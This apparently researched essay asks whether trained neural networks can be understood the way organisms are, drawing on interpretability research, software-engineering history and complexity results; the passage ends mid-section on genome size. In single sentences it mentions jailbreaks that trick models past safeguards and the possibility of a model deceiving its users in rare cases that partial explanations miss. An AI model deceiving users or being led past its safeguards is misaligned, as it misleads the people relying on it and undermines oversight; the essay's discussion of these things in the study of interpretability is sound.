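# Can learned systems be understood the way organisms are, and what does that comparison do to expectations of interpretability?

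## Trained models, organisms and what it means to understand either

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets these numbers through many small corrections, and the resulting network is called a learned model. Examples include the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and programs that recognise objects in photographs or play the board game Go.

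Nobody chose a learned model's weights, so there is no record of what they are for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the model after training and try to explain its behaviour by the computations its parts carry out. Some of them describe this as a kind of biology. In remarks to MIT Technology Review that Futurism quoted, Josh Batson of the AI company Anthropic called the work "very much a biological type of analysis", unlike maths or physics. The biological framing is the view that researchers should study learned models as biologists study organisms, by dissection, intervention and case study, and should expect them to be about as hard to understand. Critics reply that models look like organisms only because engineers build them without reasoning about what they build, or that a full mechanistic account is still attainable.

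### How training sets the weights

A network is made of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function that works roughly as a threshold. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from earlier ones. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes training as a search. Once engineers have fixed the number of neurons and the connections between them, each setting of the weights gives a different function from inputs to outputs, and the training algorithm looks for a setting that predicts well.

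To search, the algorithm needs a loss, a number that measures how far a prediction is from the right answer. The smallest network has a single weight, which it multiplies by its input. If the weight is 0.5, the input is 2 and the right answer is 3, the network outputs 1, and the squared-error loss is (3 − 1)² = 4. The slope of the loss at this weight is −8, so increasing the weight slightly would reduce the loss. The algorithm increases it by a small step, say 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, which brings the weight to 0.9, the output to 1.8 and the loss down to 1.44. Repeating this process is called gradient descent, and in a large language model it adjusts billions or even trillions of weights.

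Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how full-size language models are trained. Researchers start with random weights and give the model an enormous amount of text, with the single objective of predicting the next word in any snippet. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, and this cycle repeats trillions of times. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard University, compared the researchers' role to that of a gardener who waters and weeds a tomato plant but has no idea how the grown plant works.

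The makers of a trained model can read every weight and, for any prompt, record the activation, or output, of every component. A neuroscientist with the same access would have a perfect map of a brain and an electrode on each neuron. Yet, as Quanta Magazine notes, nobody can readily use these numbers to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) made the same point about image recognition in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students can learn to understand those lines in a course. The trained network has millions of weights, and although its builders have a complete description of it, they cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing at the weights.

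Stein and Raidl distinguish ignorance of which patterns a trained network encodes from ignorance of how training produced it. They think researchers have both kinds, and argue that full access cures neither. Small differences in the random starting weights may grow into large ones. Each correction depends on the weights left by earlier corrections, and the whole process is sensitive to the training data. A researcher can know the update rule and still be surprised by what it does over a million steps. One such surprise is grokking, in which a network that has long since memorised its training examples rather abruptly starts to get new ones right. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that anyone who does not understand a model's origins does not understand why anything in it works. If Saphra is right, studying only the finished model leaves out part of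 the explanation.

### The parts of a model and the tools for studying them

Most language models are transformers, whose layers typically have two blocks. The attention block moves information between words. In "The cat that chased the dogs was tired", the choice of "was" over "were" depends on "cat", several words back, and attention lets the model draw heavily on "cat" and only lightly on "dogs" when predicting the verb. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block contains the neurons and processes each word position separately. Both blocks add their results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each word that feeds the later layers.

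A feature is a pattern of activity inside a model that stands for something a person can name. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, give as examples an edge detector in an image model and the concept "Golden Gate Bridge". A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable task. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, defines it more briefly in *on optimism for interpretability* as features combined into an algorithm. In the sentence about the cat, a circuit might locate the subject, detect that it is singular and make "was" more likely.

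A trained model would be easy to read if each neuron held one feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes this ideal, in which one neuron fires only for the colour red and another only for a left-facing curve. Real neurons are often less selective. A famous one in InceptionV1, an early image model, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons. Two neurons can hold three features if each feature is a direction in the plane of their two activations, with 120 degrees between directions. When one feature is fully active, a reading along either of the other directions gives −0.5, and a threshold that discards negative values turns this into zero. When two features are fully active at once, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works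 only if the features seldom occur together, and it leaves no single neuron with a meaning of its own.

Researchers introduced the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary, to undo this packing. It might describe the activity of 500 neurons at a given word using 20 of 5,000 possible features. Ideally, cat faces and car fronts would be separate features. The drawback is that researchers are then studying an approximation of the model.

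Ablation is a cruder and more direct method, in which researchers switch off a part, or average it out, and see what changes. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the open language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, leaving its always-active blocks alone, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. A small share of the neurons therefore seems to account for most of the model's performance at any one word. That share is a poor guide to how much there is to understand, though. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons per word rose about twentyfold.

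Ablation can also mislead, because a part may have been in use even if switching it off changes nothing. Researchers have found models with several independent clusters of components that do the same thing. They have also seen other components take over the function of a part they had just switched off, which Quanta Magazine describes as "emergent self-repair".

Superposition is now in dispute. In October 2026, Cammarata withdrew the interpretation of InceptionV1 he had helped establish, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now says that the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function,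 but he concedes that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis, while Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks it is little more than a hunch.

Part of this has firmer support. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel, so two uses that look unrelated have the same effect on the output. Across their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position, expecting something like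 superposition in the residual stream but none in the neurons. Tigges and colleagues still count some neurons as having truly unrelated functions. How this disagreement is resolved matters for the comparison with organisms, because superposition was a main reason to think that researchers must untangle a network before they can study it.

### Four things called understanding

People who disagree about whether anyone understands these models often mean different things by the word. The three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr proposed to analyse any information-processing system help to separate these meanings: what the system computes, what procedure it uses and what hardware it runs on. As an example, He and colleagues use a supermarket cash register, which computes addition by adding the units and carrying to the tens, in hardware made of gears or silicon.

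A cashier can predict a cash register's behaviour without ever having seen inside it. Ringing up 89 and 12 will give a total of 101.

Suppose an old mechanical cash register prints 91 instead of 101. A repairer opens it and finds that the carry slipped. When the machine added 9 and 2, it kept the 1 and lost the ten. That completely explains this one answer, but the repairer may still have no idea how the register works out sales tax. An apprentice who has studied the carry lever can explain what it does in every sum that uses it, without understanding the rest of the machine. Only someone who can follow any sequence of keys through the mechanism to the printed total can explain the whole machine.

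A person can also predict every total correctly and still be wrong about how the machine works. Someone who assumes that an electronic register adds in decimal, column by column, will never predict a wrong sum, although the circuits add in binary, where 89 is 1011001. This person's account lacks what interpretability researchers call faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model does rather than another process that gives the same output.

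All four kinds of understanding have counterparts in work on learned models. Regular users of a chatbot can often guess how it will respond. To explain one answer, researchers draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on a single prompt. As for parts, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions of single neurons, then ran two demanding tests of how well each description captured its neuron. Given only the description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. When the neuron was removed, simulating its strong activations from the description repaired 73% of the restorable damage.

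A partial explanation covers one part, one behaviour or one answer, while a global explanation covers how a whole model works on all the inputs it was trained for. This distinction partly reconciles two figures from autumn 2026 that look contradictory. Cammarata finds one main job in about 90% of neuron poles. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, whom *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* cites among the sceptics, puts the understood share of the best models' inner workings below 0.01%. Someone could label nearly every gear in a cash register and still know almost nothing about how the gears produce a particular total, and a language model has vastly more parts. Neither number is a careful measurement, but they probably differ mostly because Cammarata and Hilton are counting different things.

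### The question in two halves

Are learned models like organisms in the ways that make organisms hard to understand? Which of the four kinds of understanding should researchers expect to reach, and how much of each?

Whether a model resembles an organism does not settle whether it can be understood. A model could closely resemble an organism and still be understood through patient study, since biologists have explained a good deal about living things. It could also present none of the obstacles biologists face, such as limited access, and remain opaque. He et al. recall that a complete map of the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain how its nervous system produces behaviour. With a learned model, researchers have the map, every activation and the freedom to repeat any experiment, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that this makes a network far easier to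 understand than a brain.

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a global explanation of a trained network is likely, for a reason that has little to do with biology. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. Nobody has found a short set of rules for Go, and however many a player learns, the remaining ones still contain a lot of information about how to play better. A network that plays Go well has to reflect that complexity, and one that deals with the everyday world has to store many facts that can't be derived from a principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. On this view, a faithful account of the whole model could exist but be too long for any person to grasp. Lillicrap and Kording extend the argument to brains, conjecturing that the rules of development and learning may be far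 easier to understand than the brain they produce. They do not claim to have proved the argument for networks or brains, and they allow that someone may find a language between raw weights and plain English in which a person could describe how a trained network works.

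## The argument that unclear engineering produces organisms, and the reply

Lillicrap and Kording trace the difficulty of explaining a trained network to the complicated world it has to deal with. A less flattering explanation traces it to the engineers. On this view, a learned model resembles an organism only because its makers could not reason about what they were making, and the biological framing excuses them. The argument has five steps:

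1. Engineers who can reason about a design work out how it will behave from its parts.
2. Engineers who cannot do this change things by trial and keep whatever works.
3. The changes they keep pile up, and nobody knows the reason for each one.
4. Eventually the only way to learn how the system behaves is to watch it and interfere with it.
5. People then call the system an organism, and its makers' failure passes for a property of the thing they made.

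Suppose a payroll program sometimes pays an employee twice. A programmer who understands the code finds that two parts of it both send the payment, and removes one. Another programmer, who doesn't understand it, adds a half-second delay after discovering that this makes the problem go away. After ten years and a thousand such fixes, the only way to find out what would happen without the delay is to remove it and watch.

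If the argument is right, today's models are opaque mostly because of how companies have chosen to build them, so their opacity is poor evidence about what people can understand. Programmers made most of these points about ordinary software decades before ChatGPT, though they disagreed about the cause.

### Programs that a mind can manage

In his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra urged programmers to write only "intellectually manageable programs". Two programs that do the same job can differ enormously in how easily a person can follow them, and he thought a few rules made much of the difference. One rule was that nobody should write a loop, a set of instructions the computer repeats, without proving that it will end and stating a relation that every repetition preserves.

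A loop that adds up a list of prices shows what he meant. Before it starts, the total is zero and the loop has read no prices. Each repetition reads one more price and adds it on, so the total always equals the sum of the prices read so far. The unread part of the list gets shorter every time, so the loop must end, and the total is then the sum of the whole list. This proof covers every possible list. Testing can reveal bugs but is, in Dijkstra's words, "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take more than 580 years. He wanted programmers to develop the proof and the program together, so that the proof would guide the design.

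Dijkstra also came close to the argument's conclusion. He thought the computers of the mid-1960s had serious flaws that made them very hard to program, and he regretted how many people believed that "some law of nature tells us that machines have to be that way". He also doubted that the effort needed to understand a program must grow with the square of its length, so that a program ten times as long takes a hundred times the work. With good abstractions, he thought, the effort need only grow in proportion to length.

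He forecast, less successfully, that well before 1980 programmers would be able to build the most demanding systems of his day with a few percent of the labour they then required and virtually no bugs. In 1980 Meir Lehman, who had studied successive releases of IBM's operating system OS/360, was still writing about the serious problems programmers had faced for more than two decades.

Lehman's explanation applies even to software written by competent programmers. A 2020 summary of his 1980 paper, *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution*, describes his distinction between programs that only have to satisfy a formal specification and programs that do a job in the real world. Payroll software is the second kind, so it has to change when tax rates change or the company opens an office abroad. In *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*, Lehman and Ramil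 (2001) call this evolution intrinsic to such programs, and say that a program's complexity increases as it evolves "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it". So disorder is not inevitable. Lehman even held that programmers can always divide a real-world program into modules small enough to specify exactly.

Critics of Lehman's laws objected that he had derived them from a single unusual system and had not defined his terms precisely, and that statistical tests gave some of the laws little support. Lehman and Ramil answered with data from several other companies' systems, which were broadly consistent with six of the eight laws, including the one about complexity.

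The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argues in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the knowledge that goes missing is held in people's heads. Programmers who have the "theory" of a program can explain how it relates to the world, why each part is as it is and how best to change it. Naur describes a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a machine can run, written by a team he calls group A. Group B set out to extend the compiler to a slightly larger language, and had the annotated program, extensive design notes and group A's advice. But group B several times proposed patches that would have destroyed the simplicity of the design, and group A saw at once how to do the same thing within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still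 visible, but shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory dissolves, even if computers go on running it. His case is good evidence that changes pile up without reasons, but poor evidence that the cause is an inability to reason. Group B was highly motivated and had plenty of documentation, but its members lacked the experience of having built the program.

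Many programmers have since got used to studying software by experiment. Katz (2016), in *Programming by poking*, recounts a talk in which Gerald Sussman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that engineers in the 1980s and 1990s built complex systems by combining simple parts they understood well. Now, according to a paraphrase of Sussman in *On The Need For Understanding*, they do "basic science" on other people's code libraries. In an example from *Systems that defy understanding*, a programmer who finds the comment "this can never happen" in a large system may add a line that records the event, then deploy the system to see whether it happens. The writer Stewart Brand, quoted by Farnam Street, describes getting an old system to do something new through "a series of cautious experiments". *Programming as theory-building*, from Out of the Software Crisis, compares software to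 a garden and recommends treating each part as a living thing, without suggesting that anyone has failed.

The best support for the argument is probably that people wrote every line of these programs, without a training procedure or anything biological, and still had to experiment on them to understand them.

### Deep Blue and trained models

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, shows what engineers give up when they stop working from parts they understand. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that Deep Blue's makers knew exactly what every number in the program meant. They could also have predicted, with some confidence, how changing a number would change the program's behaviour. They could not have predicted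 all its moves unaided, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. But they could explain the whole machine, and someone with enough time could have used that explanation to work out any move.

Yudkowsky contrasts this with an error in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model that answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the lab Transluce had recorded which texts most strongly activated each position in the model and trained a second model to summarise the results in English. Some of the positions most active on this question had summaries about the 11 September attacks, dates or Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauds the work but points out that the same error would be trivial to fix in a five-line program.

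The contrast is a fair measure of understanding but a weaker criticism of engineers, who had no legible alternative to today's language models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that trained models have many abilities that no human knows how to program into a machine. A calculation guides every correction during training, so the search is not blind, but the only reason engineers can give for any particular weight is that it helped reduce the loss. Engineers can choose this method while thinking clearly. The opacity still results from how they build models, so it doesn't show that all intelligent systems must be opaque.

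Researchers disputed much the same point in 2017, after Ali Rahimi, a machine-learning researcher, compared the field's practice to alchemy in a conference talk. He said he wanted to live in a society whose systems rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge" (quoted in Synced, 2017). Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, found the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also argued that researchers had abandoned neural networks for ten years or more, despite ample evidence that they worked, because of the demand for theoretical guarantees. Rahimi replied in *Response to Yann LeCun* that "math for math's sake" would not help, and that he was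 asking for simple experiments and simple theorems.

LeCun's history is a good defence of the engineers, but it gives little support to the biological framing, because in each of his examples the theory eventually arrived. It also doesn't show that we will get a global explanation of any particular model. Thermodynamics sets limits on what any steam engine can do, but it doesn't explain why a particular engine is knocking. Similarly, a theory of deep learning might explain training in general but still leave researchers to examine each trained model separately.

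The claim that changes pile up also needs qualifying. Training keeps adjusting the weights and can overwrite an early fix that has stopped helping, whereas the delay in the payroll program stays until somebody removes it. A trained model also has no forgotten reasons to recover. In Naur's terms it is dead from the start, because no team ever held its theory, and interpretability research is an attempt to revive it from the program text alone. Naur thought such revival strictly impossible. He believed that a theory includes a sense of which situations in the world resemble each other, and that nobody could express this sense as a set of rules. Interpretability researchers, however, can settle for knowing how the model gets from input to output, and they can check every guess against the model as often as they like.

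For now, researchers usually learn what a large model will do by observing it and intervening on it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, can only be found empirically. Dijkstra had the same complaint about testing. LeCun himself calls understanding these systems a kind of "physical science" in an abstract for the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* programme. But researchers have full access to the model and can do more than observe it, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite evidence that some networks have learned genuine algorithms.

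Some of the opacity may have been an avoidable product of engineering choices. Cammarata and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1. He now reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret with later, ordinary improvements to the architecture and no change in model size or training data. This fits the claim that people mistook an engineering fault for a fact of nature. It fits less well with the idea that only reasoning produces legible systems, because the designers of those improvements were trying to help deep layers learn and made them legible by accident. Being able to label neurons also falls well short of explaining the model.

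### From how a model is made to what people can know about it

Some writers do infer limits on understanding from the way models are made. *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes neural networks as grown more than designed, like other orders that arise from human action without a human plan. It therefore predicts limits to how well anyone can explain any neural network, even one far simpler than today's.

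The one-weight network that had to turn an input of 2 into an output of 3 shows why this doesn't follow. Gradient descent eventually brings its weight very close to 1.5. Nobody chose that number, yet "multiply by 1.5" is a complete description of the result. If a network has instead memorised the outcomes of 1,000 coin tosses, a full account of what it learned needs about 1,000 yes-or-no entries, as it would if a person had typed in the list. Whether a short description exists therefore depends on what the network learned, not on who or what set its weights.

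How a system was made is still some evidence of how hard it is to understand. Dijkstra's programmer can explain the finished program because the programmer's reasoning guided the writing. A model trained to predict the next word gets no direct reward for being easy to explain. It is therefore reasonable to expect a trained model to be harder to understand than a well-written program, but showing that this must remain so requires a further argument.

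Soares has a broader reason to expect a mess. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he writes that most complicated processes work for reasons that are "fascinating, complex, and kinda horrifying" up close. His examples are a bureaucracy that can look competent but is driven by office politics, a codebase that seems to run smoothly but is held together by decades-old hacks and coincidences, and biology, which looks like beautiful engineering until someone notices that our eyeballs are "installed backwards". He predicts that anyone who knew in detail how language models calculate their outputs would be horrified too.

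People made two of these examples and evolution produced one, so ugliness up close isn't unique to organisms. If nearly everything complicated looks like this, ugliness isn't reliable evidence of incompetent makers either. But these examples are only illustrations, and Soares allows some chance that an unfamiliar system will turn out to be simple and elegant. Cammarata thinks this is roughly what has happened with neurons. Both could be right, since legible neurons can still combine in messy ways.

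Soares also regrets how engineers now work. AI used to be a science, he writes, in which people tried to develop a working theory of cognition. They failed, and most of the field now builds enormous networks without trying to understand minds. But he expects that researchers could untangle the mess inside these networks, and that the untangled system would be more capable, because a tangle is presumably inefficient and prone to error. He suggests that researchers could show they had succeeded by writing small programs by hand that do parts of what only trained models could do before, and by identifying strange failures in advance.

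Neuroscientists have a separate objection to calling artificial networks "model organisms", a term for species, such as the fruit fly, that biologists study partly to learn about other species. The Transmitter's *Reserve the term 'model organism' for biological systems* (2026) argues that this use of the term may distort funding priorities and disregards how much shared evolutionary history explains. The objection concerns what a network can teach us about animals and doesn't address how well people can understand the network.

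### The premise behind the reply

The counter-argument is that a mechanistic account of a whole learned model is still possible, however the model came about. A model that does well on inputs outside its training data must have learned some regularities. Regularities allow a description shorter than a list of every case, just as an equation and a starting position give the whole path of an ideal pendulum. Researchers can look for that description in the model's weights and activations. The argument also assumes that people will be able to understand what they find.

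Compression alone doesn't guarantee that people can understand the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. They therefore state the premise as a separate conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge, provided it falls within some class of explanatory complexity. This form assumes that people have plenty of time, good explanations, memory devices and other tools. The weak form replaces "everything important" with "most important behaviour". Applied to neural networks, the principle means that people can understand the algorithms by which the networks generalise.

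Ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand networks fully, needs something close to the strong form of the conjecture, while pragmatic interpretability needs only enough understanding to solve a chosen safety task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either form is true, but call on others to make the conjecture precise and then prove or disprove it. Uri Alon's work on motifs, small wiring patterns that recur in biological networks, gives optimists some encouragement from outside computing.

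AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* rejects the premise as a mere assumption. It argues that because people cannot spell out how they make their own decisions, they should not expect to spell out how models of similar complexity make theirs. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because researchers can record every neuron in a model and rerun a decision with one switched off, which nobody can do by introspection. The essay also objects that there may be no way to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. This objection is similar to Lillicrap and Kording's and is harder to answer.

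What Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts could refute the principle. A model may use concepts that people lack, but this is no great obstacle if people can learn them. A concept is alien only if it plays a causal part in the model's computation and no explanation or translation could make it comprehensible to a human. One such concept would refute the strong form if it were vital to what the model does. To refute the weak form, someone would have to show that alien concepts lie behind most of the important behaviour.

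Showing this would be difficult. Researchers who fail to understand a component may need a better method, and Cammarata's reinterpretation of InceptionV1 is a reason not to give up early. An explanation would prove the optimists right only if it were faithful, which for Ayonrinde and Jaburi means that the intermediate activations it predicts closely match the model's own, layer by layer. Nobody has settled what "most" means, either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring the share of variance explained, but an account that covers 95% of the variance in a model's behaviour could still omit the rare cases in which the model deceives its users. They acknowledge that whether an explanation is good depends on what the person wants it for.

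The principle could also be true without making a usable explanation possible. An explanation could be clear in every sentence, contain no alien concepts, and still be a billion words long, which would take nearly 23 years to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. An optimist who wants a usable global explanation therefore has to show that it can be short as well as intelligible, and tests of length could be more practical. Researchers could fix the length of an explanation in advance, give it to people who have not seen the model, and ask them to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs or after an ablation. If the explanations had to grow almost as fast as the number of cases they covered, even for models that generalise well, that would be strong evidence against a usable explanation, though it would not refute the principle.

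## Where a trained model resembles an organism and where it does not

Organisms are hard to understand because nobody designed them, many of their parts do more than one job, and biologists can measure only a little of what happens inside a living body. A trained model also lacks a designer who could explain its parts, but researchers can measure everything in it, so the two need to be compared one property at a time.

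Many of the comparisons now in use appear in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a rough note by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. He calls them speculative, says they lean towards his own work, and warns that as a layman he may have misunderstood some of the biology.

### Training and evolution

Evolution keeps the variants that reproduce best, and training makes the changes that reduce the loss. Both processes are simple, but repeated enough times they produce something complicated that nobody planned. Olah therefore describes neural networks as an alien kind of organism, and compares the researchers who study their internals to the anatomists who performed the first dissections. Models are harder to understand because there is no designer to consult.

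Repetition makes trained models easier to understand. Many animals have bodies made of repeated segments, which presumably lets a limited amount of DNA specify a complicated body. Image models called convolutional networks also repeat structure, using the same weights at every position in a picture. Detecting vertical edges at every point of a 100-by-100 grid takes 10,000 neurons, but a researcher has to understand only one of them. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah estimates that early vision in the image model InceptionV1 has about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain. The analogy is loose because repetition evolved in animals, whereas engineers designed it into these networks.

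Separately trained networks often develop the same features, much as dolphins and bats evolved echolocation independently. Olah reports that every vision network he has studied contains neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse detail, although some of the largest models split this feature into more specialised versions. If features recur, what researchers learn about one model helps them understand the next. Olah points out that echolocation is an ability, whereas the recurring features are internal parts. When a whole circuit recurs, he thinks the closest parallel is the same mutation arising several times.

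Later work gives this analogy some support. *Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay in favour of a more physics-like approach, cites evidence that a linear map can align the internal representations of different networks. Suppose one model records an animal's size and danger as separate numbers, and another records their sum and difference. A fixed formula converts either pair into the other, so the two models hold the same information. They may still use it quite differently, so an explanation of one model's circuits might not apply to the other.

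Olah's note also compares neurons that have several unrelated roles with genes that have several unrelated effects. In cats, for example, a gene variant that makes the coat white can also cause deafness. Such parts make a system harder to study because switching one off changes several things at once. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, still describes neurons as typically having many seemingly unrelated functions. The recent work by Cammarata and by Shone and Dunlap suggests that neurons are more selective, which weakens this resemblance more than any other on Olah's list. But a neuron that seldom does two unrelated jobs at once could do different jobs at different times.

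### Features and cells

The microscope let biologists see cells, and Lindsey and colleagues hope new tools will do something similar for models. They hypothesise that features are the basic units of computation in a model, as cells are the building blocks of living things. But they warn against taking the analogy too literally, because cells are well defined, while the definition of a feature is still fuzzy and changes as the tools improve.

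This difference matters for counting. A cell has a membrane, so two biologists who count the cells in the same sample should roughly agree, and they don't usually have to worry that the microscope created the cells. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features to describe Claude 3.5 Haiku because they trained a replacement for its neurons with that many features. With a tenth as many, they would have had a different and probably coarser list, and neither list would be the true one. Their features also don't reproduce the model's activity exactly, and they have no interpretation for the remainder.

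If Cammarata is right that neurons are already legible, they would be a better counterpart to cells than features are. The architecture fixes how many neurons a model has, and every researcher who examines the model finds the same ones.

### What full access gives researchers

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* mostly lists ways in which Olah's job is easier than a neuroscientist's. Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network while it responds to millions of images. The recordings have no noise, the neurons don't tire, and if a recording is inadequate, the researcher can repeat it on the same neurons. Neuroscientists are still trying to map which neurons connect to which, and even a finished map would not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. A trained network's weights file contains all of this.

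Researchers can also change any part of a network. Olah cites work that removed trees and windows from an image generator's pictures by switching off neurons, and other work that made a game-playing agent unable to detect one kind of enemy without damaging its other skills. Because networks are easy to copy, everyone can study the same one. Olah and his collaborators all know unit 4c:447 of InceptionV1 as a car detector, and he says that when a colleague at another institution posted work made with the network's neurons, he could recognise by eye which ones the colleague had used. A neuroscientist who reads about an interesting neuron in someone else's laboratory animal can never examine that neuron. Researchers outside an AI company need the company to release a model's weights before they get most of these advantages.

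All of this makes models easier to study than organisms, but it doesn't guarantee that the results will make sense. Researchers can record a model's activations on one prompt and insert them while it processes another, and they have used this to find where a model stores certain facts. But Quanta Magazine reports that they can sometimes alter the information a model has about a concept by changing a part other than the one that seemed to store it.

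Relying on access also faces a mathematical objection. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) analyzes the problem of determining whether a given network contains a circuit of at most a certain number of neurons that produces the same output on its own. For tiny networks, a computer can try every set of neurons. A network of 50 neurons has about a million billion sets, which a computer testing a billion a second would get through in 13 days. With 100 neurons, it would need about 40 trillion years.

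A cleverer method would not help in general. The clique problem is to find out whether some group of a given size at a party have all met one another, given which pairs of guests have met. Most mathematicians believe that no method can solve every case of it quickly. Adolfi and colleagues showed how to turn any such party into a network with one neuron for each guest, one for each pair who have met, and two extra. The party includes four guests who have all met one another exactly when some circuit of 12 neurons is enough to produce the network's output. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit in any network would therefore also solve the clique problem quickly. They proved similar results for circuits that have to work on every input, and for methods that only approximate the smallest circuit.

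These proofs concern the worst case, in which networks encode hard puzzles. Trained models may be much easier to search, and researchers can also settle for a circuit that is larger than necessary. The same search would be no easier in a brain, and the measurements would be far worse. But the proofs do show that being able to measure everything in a network does not make it easy to find the part that matters. In practice researchers use approximate searches, and *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the circuit they find may depend heavily on how they measure performance and how much loss of performance they accept.

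### Regions that stay in the same place

Some people who have studied brains think they are easier to understand than artificial networks at the level of whole systems. The substantia nigra, a region important for movement, is in nearly the same place and does nearly the same job in everyone, and other species have it too. Genes lay down most of the brain's long-range wiring before birth, and learning mainly adjusts the strength of connections and rewires over short distances. Training imposes no comparable plan on a network, so the same ability may end up in different places in two models that started from different random weights, or be spread over many layers. Lillicrap and Kording also allow that brains may be easier to understand in some respects, possibly because they are strongly modular.

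Having stable regions across individuals makes brains easier to study, though the advantage is smaller than it looks. Neuroscientists need that stability because they can't study one brain indefinitely and have to apply what they learn from one individual to the next. Researchers who study a model can work on the same copy for years. But when a company releases a new model, they have to start a new map. How much of the old map they can reuse depends on how far features and circuits recur across models, so the evidence for convergence matters here as well.

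It is also possible to know where a brain region is without knowing how it works. A doctor may know that damage to the substantia nigra impairs movement but not what its neurons compute. Models are not completely uniform either, and Olah's note mentions components of image models that specialise in particular tasks, which he compares to brain regions. Engineers could encourage such specialisation by dividing a network into parts with only narrow connections between them, although it isn't clear how far they could divide it without making the model worse.

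### The size of a genome and the size of a model

An organism might seem to have a shorter description than a trained model. Lillicrap and Kording calculate that human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits of information (about 3 billion letters at two bits each), or 0.75 gigabytes. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has about 35 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up 70 gigabytes, about 93 times as much as the genome.

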